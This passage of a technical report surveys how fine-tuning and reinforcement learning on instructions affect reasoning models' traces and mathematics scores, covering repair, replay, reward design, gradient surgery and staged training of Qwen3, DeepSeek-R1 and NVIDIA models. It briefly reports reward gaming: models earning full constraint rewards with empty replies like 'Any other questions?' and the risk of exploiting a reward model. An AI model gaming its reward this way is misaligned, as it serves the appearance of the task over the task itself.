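where $s_i$ is one of the $N$ tokens in those solutions, and $q$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give it. $B$ was 0.111 for the repeated-text model, which makes each token about 10% less likely on average, and nearly zero for the once-trained and fresh-solution models. Most of the change came from places where the repeated-text model still preferred the base model's favourite token but had become too certain of it.

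To test whether excess certainty explained the fragility, Sheikh trained another model once on solutions sampled at a low temperature, which makes a model more certain without repeating any text. Its $B$ reached 0.082, but both stress tests did it almost no harm. A high $B$ is therefore a reason to be careful, but it doesn't prove that a model is fragile. Calculating $B$ also requires the base model, which developers don't always publish.

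These results concern reasoning the base model could already do. Sheikh also taught the model a new procedure, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7 within a tight token limit. Repetition mainly hurt learning: the model trained with repetition got 38% correct, compared with 66% for the model trained once. The instruction stress test eliminated the new skill in all three models.

### Suppressed or erased?

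When a model stops solving problems after fine-tuning, the ability may be suppressed, in which case a small intervention restores it, or erased, in which case the model would have to relearn it. Sheikh applied increasingly strong interventions to the damaged models.

The weakest intervention was to open the trace for the model by supplying the opening delimiter. After the instruction stress test's twenty updates on ordinary instructions, none of the 9-billion-parameter models that Sheikh checked, including the base model, opened a trace on its own, and free accuracy dropped to between 22% and 34%. With the delimiter supplied, the base and once-trained models were as accurate as before, so they had lost only the tendency to open a trace. The repeated-text model recovered to only 59%. Free accuracy alone would have understated this difference, because the repeated-text and once-trained models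 were 10 points apart on it, compared with 35 points with forced traces.

The repeated-text model often gave up after a few lines. Sheikh therefore added the word "Wait" whenever it stopped before 1,024 tokens or without a boxed answer, up to eight times. When that brought back less than half of the loss, Sheikh turned to a little more training. These are the model's forced accuracies after each treatment:

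| Treatment | After the instruction stress test | After the bare-answer stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Opening delimiter only | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| "Wait", up to eight times | 71.7 | 26.1 |
| 1 update on new mathematics solutions | 84.7 | 51.0 |
| 5 updates on new mathematics solutions | 93.9 | 92.8 |
| 20 updates on the reasoning format | 94.0 | 92.3 |
| Once-trained model, for comparison | 94.7 | 94.8 |

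Let $a_0$ be the damaged model's accuracy, $a_k$ its accuracy after $k$ updates of repair and $a_{\text{ref}}$ that of the once-trained model after the same stress test. The share of the gap that the repair closes is

$$R_k = \frac{a_k - a_0}{a_{\text{ref}} - a_0}.$$

After the instruction stress test, five updates using 160 examples in total raised the score from 59.3 to 93.9, closing 98% of the gap to 94.7. The same treatment brought the model trained on repeated gpt-oss-120b traces, which had fallen to 1.1%, back up to 91.5%.

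The last treatment restored almost all of the model's accuracy on competition mathematics, although only about 1% to 1.5% of its prompts were mathematical word problems. Its training examples were the base model's responses to everyday chat prompts, each with a complete reasoning trace before the answer. This makes it unlikely that the five updates on mathematics worked by teaching the model mathematics. The model still had its mathematical ability but had stopped reasoning to the end before answering.

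Sheikh had decided beforehand to count the ability as lost if more than half of the extra damage remained after the "Wait" test. More than half did remain, but the retraining experiments then contradicted the conclusion that the ability was lost. If a developer can't revive a model's reasoning with prompts, the ability may still be there.

Sheikh used LoRA throughout, which leaves the original weights unchanged, and repair may be harder after full fine-tuning. The recovery figures are also forced accuracies, so they don't measure whether the repaired model opens a trace by itself.

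Forced accuracy can stay high when the trace is broken, because Sheikh's scoring accepts a boxed answer inside a trace that never closes. After sixty updates at the lower rate, some repeated-text models still scored about 85% but closed the trace in only 29% to 38% of their outputs, compared with about 96% for the once-trained models. Software that deletes the trace would have found no response in most of those repeated-text models' outputs. The valid reasoning rate would have shown the problem.

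### Replaying reasoning data

Replay mixes some earlier training data into the new training to help the model retain what it learned before. Sheikh replaced two of the 32 examples in each batch (6.25%) with texts from the model's own reasoning training. In runs of sixty updates at the lower learning rate, replay reduced the repeated-text model's extra loss from 13.1 points to 1.1, which is within the margin of error. With repeated gpt-oss-120b traces, it reduced the extra loss from 6.9 points to slightly below zero. Sheikh didn't try replay at the higher rate, where the damage was much greater.

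Developers adapting a published model often lack its original reasoning data, but they can use the unmodified model to generate a substitute. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture that included traces generated by the original model, to retain its reasoning, and part of the model's public post-training data. Sheikh's repair with chat responses also used traces from the base model, and these needed no answer key. Keeping only outputs with a closed trace followed by a response, as Sheikh did, is a sensible filter.

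Ordinary replay trains the model to reproduce the old text. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that penalising changes in the model's predictions on that text works better. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and requires the original model's predictions as well as the text. Replay also let the paper's models train at a high learning rate without forgetting much. But the replay data came from pre-training, so it is unclear whether this also holds for reasoning traces, and a low rate remains the safer choice.

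### A sequence to follow

For a developer with an instruction dataset that has no traces, the evidence supports working in roughly this order:

1. Run the original model on a fixed set of prompts. Record its free and forced accuracy, valid reasoning rate, median trace length and hard accuracy on constraints, and save a few hundred complete outputs for replay.
2. Put an empty block in every training example and mask it. If the original model often fails to open a trace, try an unmasked block as well.
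3. Use a low learning rate and save checkpoints often. Sheikh's lower rate of $10^{-4}$ was still ten times the one at which Twist and colleagues saw traces collapse, so no single number is safe.
4. Mix in some reasoning data. Two examples in every batch of 32 were enough in Sheikh's test.
5. Repeat the measurements at several checkpoints, including on tasks outside the training data. Compare free accuracy, forced accuracy and the valid rate in forced runs to find out whether the model fails to open its trace or to complete it.
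6. If the trace is damaged, train briefly on complete reasoning outputs, starting with about 160 examples, and measure everything again.

Another way to repair the reasoning trace is to merge the tuned model with the original reasoning model, as Feng, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) do in *Leveraging Instruction Tuning and Merging for Reasoning Model Adaptation*. This report discusses other merging methods later.

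No one has tested the whole sequence. Sheikh combined replay with the lower learning rate but used no mask, and tested the repair only on models that had gone through the stress tests without replay. Twist and colleagues tested masks without replay, and varied the learning rate only in unmasked runs. Neither study measured how well the models followed constraints. Masking reduced how much chemistry Qwen3-8B learned, and it might also weaken the learning of constraints. Repair training could undo some of the gain in compliance, so a developer should check hard accuracy again before accepting a model whose traces have recovered.

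## Reinforcement learning on instructions: when reasoning holds and when it falls

Masks, replay and repair are all meant to stop fine-tuning from teaching a model to skip its reasoning trace. Reinforcement learning avoids most of that problem because the model trains on its own outputs, including the traces. It can still lower mathematics scores. Two studies from 2026 differ on how often that happens, but much of the difference concerns chat rather than instructions.

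### The reward

In instruction-following reinforcement learning, a program checks each response against the constraints in the prompt. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (Cai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) rewards soft accuracy, the share of constraints that a response meets. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), a comparison of ways to train one model in several domains, rewards hard accuracy instead, so a response that breaks any constraint earns nothing. Both use GRPO to turn the rewards in each group of responses into scores.

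Take the train problem again, with its 40-word limit, closing phrase and ban on commas, and suppose the model writes four outputs:

| Output | Constraints met | Reward, share | Score | Reward, all or nothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | +1.41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | −1.41 | 0 | −0.58 |

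The share reward distinguishes a near miss from a bad failure. It also still works if the first output contains a stray comma, whereas the all-or-nothing reward would be 0 for all four outputs and the model would learn nothing from the group. Such all-zero groups are common when prompts have many constraints. Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Trade-off*, address this by also training on easier versions of each prompt, with one constraint, then two, and so on up to five. When they left out the easier versions, one model's IFEval score ended at 67.7 instead of 71.7.

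Neither reward evaluates the content. A response consisting only of "Any other questions?" meets all three constraints and earns the full reward, which is why Goldstein and colleagues' model wrote shorter and shorter responses. Mixing in problems with known answers rewards the model for continuing to solve them.

### Why the trace usually survives

Supervised fine-tuning on bare answers pushes hard on the thinking delimiters because every example has them in the wrong place, or not at all. GRPO has no such examples. If all the outputs in a group open with the same delimiter $d$, and every token has equal weight in the loss, that delimiter's contribution to the first update is

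$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d \mid x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\Big) \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d \mid x) = 0,$$

because the scores $A_i$ in a group always add up to zero. The good outputs push the delimiter's probability up exactly as much as the bad ones push it down. The rest of each trace does get a signal, but the signal favours traces that led to compliant responses, and nothing in it tells the model to stop reasoning.

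The protection fails if the model sometimes skips its trace and scores better when it does. Outputs without a trace then get positive scores, so training makes them more common. This could plausibly happen with the Qwen3 models, which followed IFEval's constraints slightly better with the trace switched off.

A developer can help preserve a model's mathematics accuracy during later chat training by making the reward depend on the tags in its output. Cai and colleagues tried this while training a model first on mathematics and then on chat. When they rewarded only correct answers, mathematics accuracy was high after the first stage but dropped sharply during the second. Checking that all the required tags appeared somewhere in the output didn't prevent the drop. When a correct answer earned nothing unless the tags were in the right order, accuracy started lower but kept rising during the chat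 stage.

### Two studies with opposite findings

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, chat and instructions, either one after another or mixed in the same batches. The table gives the average score in each domain. The chat average can go below zero because one of its tests is scored from −100 to 100.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | Chat | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
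| Chat, then mathematics | 60.4 | 41.0 | 24.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics, then instructions | 59.9 | 31.5 | 39.2 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 | 24.8 |
| Mathematics, then chat, then instructions | 0.9 | 20.3 | 26.2 |
| Mathematics and chat, mixed | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 |
| All three, mixed | 59.3 | 49.3 | 33.2 |

They conclude that the domains interfere substantially in either arrangement. The collapse to 0.9 is the most alarming result, but the model probably did not forget mathematics. The tests include primary-school word problems, and the same model still scored 35.3 on general knowledge and logic, above the 30.4 of the model trained in the other order. Its instruction score barely rose either. It may have stopped writing answers in a form the grader could read. The valid reasoning rate or forced accuracy would have helped show whether it did.

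In the other order, the instruction stage lowered the mathematics score by half a point and the chat score by almost ten. Mixing mathematics and chat in training also hurt chat more than mathematics. A model trained only on mathematics scored 61.3 in that domain, about 2 points above the two-domain mixture. The chat specialist scored 47.9 on chat, about 10 points above the mixture. Adding instructions to the mixture raised chat to 49.3 and left mathematics unchanged.

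*To Mix or To Merge* reports almost no interference. The starting point was Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, and separate runs then applied reinforcement learning to mathematics, coding, science, instructions or tool use, or to all five together. These are some of the scores:

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Instructions only | Mathematics only | All five, mixed |
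|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 56.04 | 67.81 | 77.66 | 81.20 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.30 | 60.52 | 70.42 | 73.39 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 55.92 | 60.80 | 59.59 | 63.21 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.68 | 49.62 | 58.46 | 53.62 |
| IFEval | 79.48 | 90.94 | 80.59 | 93.53 |
| IFBench | 38.44 | 59.52 | 40.14 | 61.22 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 50.05 | 50.55 | 50.32 | 60.74 |

Training on instructions alone did not lower the score on any of the nine benchmarks, and it raised the AIME 2024 score by almost 12 points. The mixed model also beat the mathematics specialist on both years of AIME, even though only about a quarter of its prompts were mathematics. It trained for 1,000 steps, so it had about 250 steps' worth of mathematics, compared with the specialist's 400.

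The averages hide losses on some individual problems. On one AIME 2025 problem, the success rate fell from 81% with the specialist to 58% with the mixed model, while on another it rose from 5% to 55%.

### What could explain the clash

The two studies differ in nearly everything that might matter:

| | Cai and colleagues | *To Mix or To Merge* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
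| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | None | 14 million examples, about 7,000 tokens per response |
| Domains | Mathematics, chat, instructions | Mathematics, coding, science, instructions, tool use |
| Rewards | Programs, plus a reward model for chat | Programs only |
| Longest response in training | 4,096 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
| Outputs sampled for the instruction domain alone | About 127,000 | About 819,000 |

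Earlier training on long responses is a plausible cause. A model that already reasons reliably may need only small changes to follow more constraints, while one that starts from scratch has to learn reasoning, chat and instruction following at the same time. *To Mix or To Merge* acknowledges that the fine-tuning stage may have helped the domains support each other, but it reports no run without that stage. Nobody has tested the token limit on its own either. A limit of 4,096 tokens leaves little room for the traces that solve AIME problems, so Cai and colleagues had less long reasoning to lose.

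The evidence on the choice of domains is stronger. In *CARE-RL*, Zhang, Wu and Lu (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on one domain at a time. Training on instructions raised the instruction average from 28.7 to 38.6 and lowered the mathematics score only from 53.5 to 52.7. Adding a chat stage afterwards lowered mathematics to 48.1, while chat training alone lowered it from 53.5 to 51.6. Chat training therefore seems to harm mathematics more than instruction training does, perhaps because a reward model gives higher scores to a different style of writing from the one that solves problems.

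However, Zhang and colleagues' results warrant some caution. Of their sixteen scores for sequential training on Qwen2.5-7B, eleven match Cai and colleagues' scores to the decimal, and four of those eleven are listed under a different benchmark. They also trained with LoRA and limits of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, so their results are weak evidence about models with long traces.

Chat may not be the only problem. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One Step, One Lead*, mixed chat with mathematics, code and instructions, and found that Qwen3-4B did clearly worse than separately trained models in mathematics and instruction following as well as chat. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 20.7% on IFBench after plain mixing, compared with 21.0% before training. Mixed training can evidently fail to improve instruction following at all, whatever its effect on reasoning.

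Cai and colleagues varied the length of training and the proportions of the mixture. A mixture of 90% mathematics and 10% chat still performed worse than the mathematics specialist. Doubling the training improved results when mathematics came first and worsened them when chat came first. More training therefore does not always fix interference in their setting, but neither study tested the other's recipe, which would settle the matter.

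Until someone runs that experiment, *To Mix or To Merge* is the closer guide for a developer whose model already writes long traces and whose rewards all come from programs, although it tested only one 4-billion-parameter model. A developer who also trains on open-ended chat will probably have more trouble.

### Mixing, merging or distilling

A developer can also train a separate specialist in each domain and combine them afterwards, either by merging their weights or by on-policy distillation, in which one student learns from all of them. *To Mix or To Merge* compares these options from the same starting model:

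| Method | Average of nine tests | AIME 2024 | IFEval | IFBench | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 61.18 | 81.20 | 93.53 | 61.22 | 10,051 |
| Specialists, plain average of weights | 53.74 | 67.55 | 84.84 | 40.82 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, TIES merging | 61.00 | 81.15 | 92.61 | 54.76 | 15,779 |
| Specialists, on-policy distillation | 61.57 | 80.57 | 93.90 | 59.18 | 17,230 |

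TIES is a merging method that resolves disagreements between the specialists before combining them. Apart from the plain average, the methods are too close to rank by their overall scores, so the choice depends on compute. Mixed training used 58% as many GPU-hours as training specialists and then distilling them. When each specialist was trained for only 200 steps to bring the compute budgets closer, specialists plus merging averaged 57.03, about 4 points behind the mixed model. However, if good specialists already exist, merging them takes almost no additional compute.

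Mixed training sharply lowered the models' scores at judging their own reasoning, a drop that the benchmark scores don't show. Each model had to read its own reasoning traces, without the final answers, and judge whether the reasoning was sufficient. The average score on this task was 83.3 before reinforcement learning, 82.3 after weight merging and 81.0 after distillation, but 58.1 after mixed training. For IFEval traces, it fell from 72.3 to 27.5. Some of this drop may be a formatting problem, because any reply without a readable verdict counted as "insufficient". A developer who wants the model to check its own work should test this ability separately.

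### Gradient surgery

When domains conflict, one remedy is to edit the updates. In mixed training, each domain produces its own gradient, the direction in which the weights should move to improve performance in that domain. Adding the gradients can cancel useful progress. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient for mathematics is $g_1 = (1, 0)$, and the gradient for instruction following is $g_2 = (-1, 1)$. Their sum is $(0, 1)$. To a first approximation, an update helps a domain by its inner product with that domain's gradient, so this update helps instruction following by 1 and mathematics by 0.

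Gradient surgery looks for pairs with a negative inner product, here $g_1 \cdot g_2 = -1$, and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other:

$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\, g_2 = (1,0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1,1) = (0.5,\, 0.5),$$

$$g_2' = g_2 - \frac{g_2 \cdot g_1}{\|g_1\|^2}\, g_1 = (-1,1) + (1,0) = (0,\, 1).$$

The new sum is $(0.5, 1.5)$. It still helps instructions by 1, and now helps mathematics by 0.5.

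Cai and colleagues apply this separately to each module of the network, such as one layer's attention block. A single check on the whole model can miss local conflicts. If the example above describes one module and a second module has gradients $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, the inner products are −1 and +2. Their sum is positive, so whole-model surgery would change nothing. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) describes a similar pattern in real training, where the gradients for mathematics and question answering looked unrelated overall but consistently conflicted within individual modules. Whole-model surgery can also change too much, because one badly conflicting module can trigger changes in all the others.

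The extra computing is trivial, about 163 seconds in a 30-hour run, although the method has to hold a separate gradient for each domain in memory. Its benefits vary a good deal. The scores below are averages over different sets of tests, so they are comparable only within a row:

| Source | Domains trained | Model | Plain mixing | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, chat | Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 44.9 |
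| Cai and colleagues | Mathematics, chat | Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9 | 30.2 |
| Cai and colleagues | The same, plus instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.6 | 45.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | The same, plus instructions | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.3 | 32.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, chat, instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.2 | 45.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mathematics, chat, instructions | Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 49.3 |
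| Lin and colleagues | Mathematics, code, chat, instructions | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Lin and colleagues | Mathematics, code, chat, instructions | Qwen3-8B-Base | 35.1 | 32.7 |

The gains of 4.3 and 4.5 points that Cai and colleagues highlight come from training on mathematics and chat alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, most of the gain was in chat, which rose from 38.0 to 50.6, while mathematics rose by about 1 point. When instructions were added to the mixture, surgery made almost no difference to Qwen2.5-7B, though it still helped Llama. On Qwen3-8B-Base, surgery more than halved the coding score, from 21.2% to 8.8%.

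Conflict between gradients may also be a poor guide to where training does harm. In small controlled experiments on Qwen3-4B, Lin and colleagues found that conflict between gradients at the same moment barely predicted how much the next update damaged a task. A better predictor, though still modest, with a correlation of 0.40, was how far an update reversed the previous update's effect on the probabilities of individual tokens. Their method favours one domain at each step and discourages such reversals. It had the best overall average on both models, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it left IFBench at 19.3%, no better than before training. On Qwen3-8B-Base, a small penalty for drifting from the starting model did nearly as well overall (37.0 against 37.4) and had the highest instruction score. The penalty is much simpler, so it seems sensible to try it first.

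### Starting from a finished reasoning model

All the runs described so far were meant to build several abilities at once. Ren and colleagues instead trained finished reasoning models to follow instructions better, which is the main subject of this report. Their constraints include 23 types that a program can check and 25 that it can't, such as a role or an author's style.

For the second group, they trained a small classifier without any human labels. The model responds to a prompt with a given constraint and to the same prompt without it, and the classifier learns from these responses as examples of compliance and failure, respectively. The reward is the classifier's estimated probability of compliance. The classifier takes 0.3 seconds per group of responses, compared with 35.7 for QwQ-32B as a judge, but agrees less well with human rankings than QwQ-32B does. Using the classifier alone,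 without the program checks, lowered the final IFEval score from 71.7 to 67.5.

They also put 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions into the training data, and ran 260 steps with responses of up to 8,192 tokens. These are the results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (prompt-level, loose) | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| ComplexBench | 55.2 | 60.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.1 | 50.0 |
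| BBEH (varied hard reasoning) | 47.5 | 48.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.1 | 56.2 |
| Average of the last six | 52.0 | 52.0 |

The average held steady, but competition mathematics scores fell slightly in both years of AIME. With 30 attempts per problem, the difference between two versions of a model has a standard error of roughly 2 points for a single year, so the 2.7-point drop could be noise. It could also be a real decline, offset in the average by gains in logic.

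IFEval also rose from 42.3 to 58.8 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 79.7 to 87.1 for an 8-billion one, but Ren and colleagues report the reasoning tests only for the 7-billion models. Although the 8-billion model followed instructions better, its score on WritingBench, a test of open-ended writing, fell from 7.6 to 7.1.

They also did not run the same training without the mathematics and science problems, so it is unknown whether those problems protected the model's reasoning or whether it would have survived anyway, as it did in *To Mix or To Merge*. Including them takes little extra effort and may protect reasoning. During training, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's outputs first grew longer and then shorter, most of all on science questions, so a developer repeating this training should watch the median trace length as well as accuracy.

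### Training with the trace switched off

Outputs without a trace are shorter, which makes reinforcement learning on a hybrid model like Qwen3 cheaper if the developer switches the trace off. One might worry that this would wear away the model's reasoning, as fine-tuning on empty blocks does. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* found the opposite when it applied GRPO to three Qwen3 models on mathematics, with the template always supplying an empty block. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on three years of AIME:

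| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average length | Phrases like "wait" or "let me check" per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace off, before training | 17% | 2,700 tokens | 1.3 |
| Trace off, after training | 43% | 7,200 tokens | 13.0 |
| Trace on, before training | 74% | 16,000 to 18,000 tokens | 120 to 130 |

The model had started to reason at length in its response. To find out whether this caused the higher accuracy, the experimenters isolated the small part of the model's internal activations that best separates the two modes. As the trained model wrote, they kept replacing that part with values from the original model, and 75% of the accuracy gain disappeared. Replacing a random part of the same size removed none of the gain. They also scaled up the change that training had made to the weights. At three times the original change, 51% of responses contained a closing delimiter for a trace that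 the model had never opened, usually near the end, where a real trace would close. Accuracy peaked at 72%, below the 74% that the original model reached with its trace on.

The reward explains much of this. Among answers to the same question, the correct ones tended to look slightly more like the model's own reasoning traces, so GRPO reinforced that style. A single update computed from the real scores moved the model towards its reasoning mode, but shuffling the scores within each group removed the effect.

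A similar effect might explain the 12-point AIME gain from instruction training in *To Mix or To Merge*. That model had already learned to reason from millions of examples, and further reinforcement learning of almost any kind may have made it use that ability more reliably. *The Thinking Leakage* cites earlier work in which even random rewards produced most of the usual mathematics gain in Qwen models. No one has tested this explanation for instruction training.

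The leakage study rewarded only correct mathematics, where longer reasoning helps. A reward for following constraints may not favour longer reasoning, and a word limit would penalise it, because all the reasoning counts as part of the response when the trace is off. A developer who trains on constraints this way should test the model afterwards with the trace on and off.

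## The order of training stages in developers' own records

Most of the experiments above used small models and changed one or two stages at a time. Developers of released models train them in four or more stages, and some publish the scores after each one. In these records, the reinforcement learning stages that taught instruction following raised compliance a good deal and changed competition mathematics scores by at most 3 points. The order of the stages had more effect on how highly human judges rated the model.

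### Thinking mode fusion in Qwen3

Qwen trained its two largest Qwen3 models in four stages. The first two build long reasoning through brief fine-tuning on checked traces, then reinforcement learning on 3,995 problems. The third, thinking mode fusion, is supervised fine-tuning on examples with and without traces, so that one model can respond either way. The last, general reinforcement learning, covers more than 20 kinds of task, including following format and length constraints and using the thinking delimiters correctly.

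Fusion uses the same empty block that made traces disappear in Twist and colleagues' experiments, but two features of the data probably protected the model. The examples without a trace included Qwen3's command for switching reasoning off, so the model could learn to skip the trace only after that command. The examples with traces were the model's own outputs from the end of the second stage, filtered for quality, which amounts to replay. These are the scores for Qwen3-32B in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*:

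| Test | After reasoning training | After fusion, trace on | After general training, trace on | After general training, trace off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Multi-IF (several turns, eight languages) | 61.4 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 70.7 |
| LengthCtrl (writing to a target length) | 62.6 | 70.6 | 73.5 | 87.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 54.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 31.0 |
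| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.3 |

With the trace on, IFEval rose by 12 points over the two stages, while AIME fell by 2.4 and LiveCodeBench by 2.7. The AIME loss is less than one problem out of 30, but AIME and LiveCodeBench both fell at each stage, which makes pure noise less likely. Qwen accepted the losses for the sake of versatility. It conjectures that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialised ability on hard problems, but the table can't show whether this is right, because each stage changed both the data and the training method.

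Fusion alone didn't make switching between modes fully reliable. On Qwen's own test, which uses conversations containing commands to turn reasoning on and off, the model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning.

The LengthCtrl scores are odd because the same weights did 14 points better with the reasoning trace off, whereas Senthil Kumar found that Qwen3 models met word-count constraints more often with it on. LengthCtrl measures how far creative writing is from its target length, and hitting a target may be a different skill from staying within a limit.

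This record also contains little information about the smaller Qwen3 models in the experiments above, which learned from larger models instead of going through the four stages.

### Separate models again

Qwen gave up the combined design about three months after releasing it. ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* quotes the announcement of 21 July 2025, which cited discussions with the community and the aim of getting the best possible quality from each kind of model. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the split a reversal of April's approach. According to Qwen's model card, the new 235-billion-parameter reasoning model works only with the trace on and reasons at greater length.

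The new model was much better at coding. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists LiveCodeBench v6 scores of 78.7 for the new model and 67.3 for the original with its trace on. Longer traces and other changes in training could account for much of that gap, so it is weak evidence that combining the modes held the original back.

NVIDIA's own models allow a closer comparison. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B-Base on the same reasoning data. One copy also learned to respond without a trace, from general prompts that each came with a response in both modes. These are the scores with the trace on:

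| Test | Reasoning only, after fine-tuning | Two modes, after fine-tuning | Reasoning only, final | Two modes, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 72.8 | 81.4 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 56.7 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 26.1 | 38.5 | 37.2 |

Apart from an early gap in software repair, the second mode barely reduced performance. So a two-mode model doesn't have to reason worse, at least at 8 billion parameters and with data prepared this way.

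### DeepSeek-R1's intermediate checkpoints

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, far more than the models in the controlled experiments. *DeepSeek-R1* gives scores for R1-Zero, for three intermediate checkpoints called Dev1 to Dev3, and for the finished model:

| Checkpoint | Latest training | IFEval | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 46.6 | 77.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |
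| Dev1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of conversational traces | 71.7 | 59.0 | 66.1 | 57.5 |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning, mainly on reasoning | 72.0 | 74.0 | 70.7 | 63.5 |
| Dev3 | Fine-tuning on reasoning and general data | 78.1 | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning and general data | 83.3 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

From R1-Zero to Dev1, IFEval rises by 25 points and AIME falls by 19. DeepSeek attributes the AIME drop to the small size of the fine-tuning set. DeepSeek built R1 on the same base model as R1-Zero, not on R1-Zero itself, so the drop mostly reflects how much less reasoning a few thousand examples teach than a long reinforcement learning run does. It doesn't measure how much reasoning an instruction stage would remove from a finished model.

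The next step, reinforcement learning on reasoning, raised the model's AIME score by 15 points and left its IFEval score unchanged. Training for reasoning therefore didn't reduce compliance here, perhaps because the model had already learned to follow instructions from its fine-tuning examples.

In the final stage, DeepSeek combined reasoning problems with general requests, and IFEval rose another 5 points with no loss on AIME. The score on ArenaHard, in which a judge model estimates which responses people would prefer, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. This stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used the general instruction data and preference rewards only in the last 400. With more steps using preference rewards, the model could learn to exploit the reward model instead of writing better responses.

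Some of the finished model's scores remained below R1-Zero's, by 4 points on GPQA-Diamond and 9 on a Chinese mathematics competition. A small fine-tuning set explains Dev1's low scores better than it explains these gaps, which remained after all the later training. The reward for keeping the trace in one language may be part of the reason, since DeepSeek found that it slightly reduced performance.

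### Preferences first, then instructions

Wang and colleagues trained their models in one domain after another. They began with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's choices scores each response. Instructions, mathematics, coding and software repair followed. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model that always reasons:

| After | IFEval | IFBench | ArenaHard | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
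|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 23.2 | 71.7 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| RLHF | 45.5 | 23.9 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instructions | 83.3 | 42.1 | 86.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.7 | 39.8 | 84.0 | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| Coding | 83.1 | 41.8 | 85.4 | 81.8 | 71.0 |
| Software repair | 83.7 | 41.4 | 85.8 | 81.4 | 71.4 |

RLHF lowered the model's IFEval score by 21 points. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores for qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict constraints, and that the training prompts resembled IFEval's.

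The same RLHF stage improved mathematics and coding, although chat training mostly harmed mathematics in the smaller experiments of the previous section. A likely reason is that RLHF taught the model to finish its outputs. After fine-tuning, small and medium-sized models left 15% to 20% of their AIME outputs incomplete at 32,000 tokens. RLHF had a limit of 12,000 tokens, and outputs that never closed their reasoning trace usually got low rewards, so the model became less repetitive. Wang and colleagues also kept mathematics out of the RLHF prompts; in early runs that included it, AIME 2025 scores dropped by 2%.

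The instruction stage had to avoid undoing the gain in human preference. In early tests, a reward for constraints alone lowered ArenaHard, so Wang and colleagues combined the constraint check with the reward model. Let $\hat{s}_i$ be the reward model's score for response $i$, rescaled within its group to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 + \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-\hat{s}_i}} & \text{if the response passes the constraint check,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

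A compliant response scores 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above the group's average and 1.27 if it is one below. A response to the train problem that consists only of "Any other questions?" would still score higher than any response that breaks a constraint, but lower than a compliant one that solves the problem well. The ArenaHard score still fell by 3.6 points.

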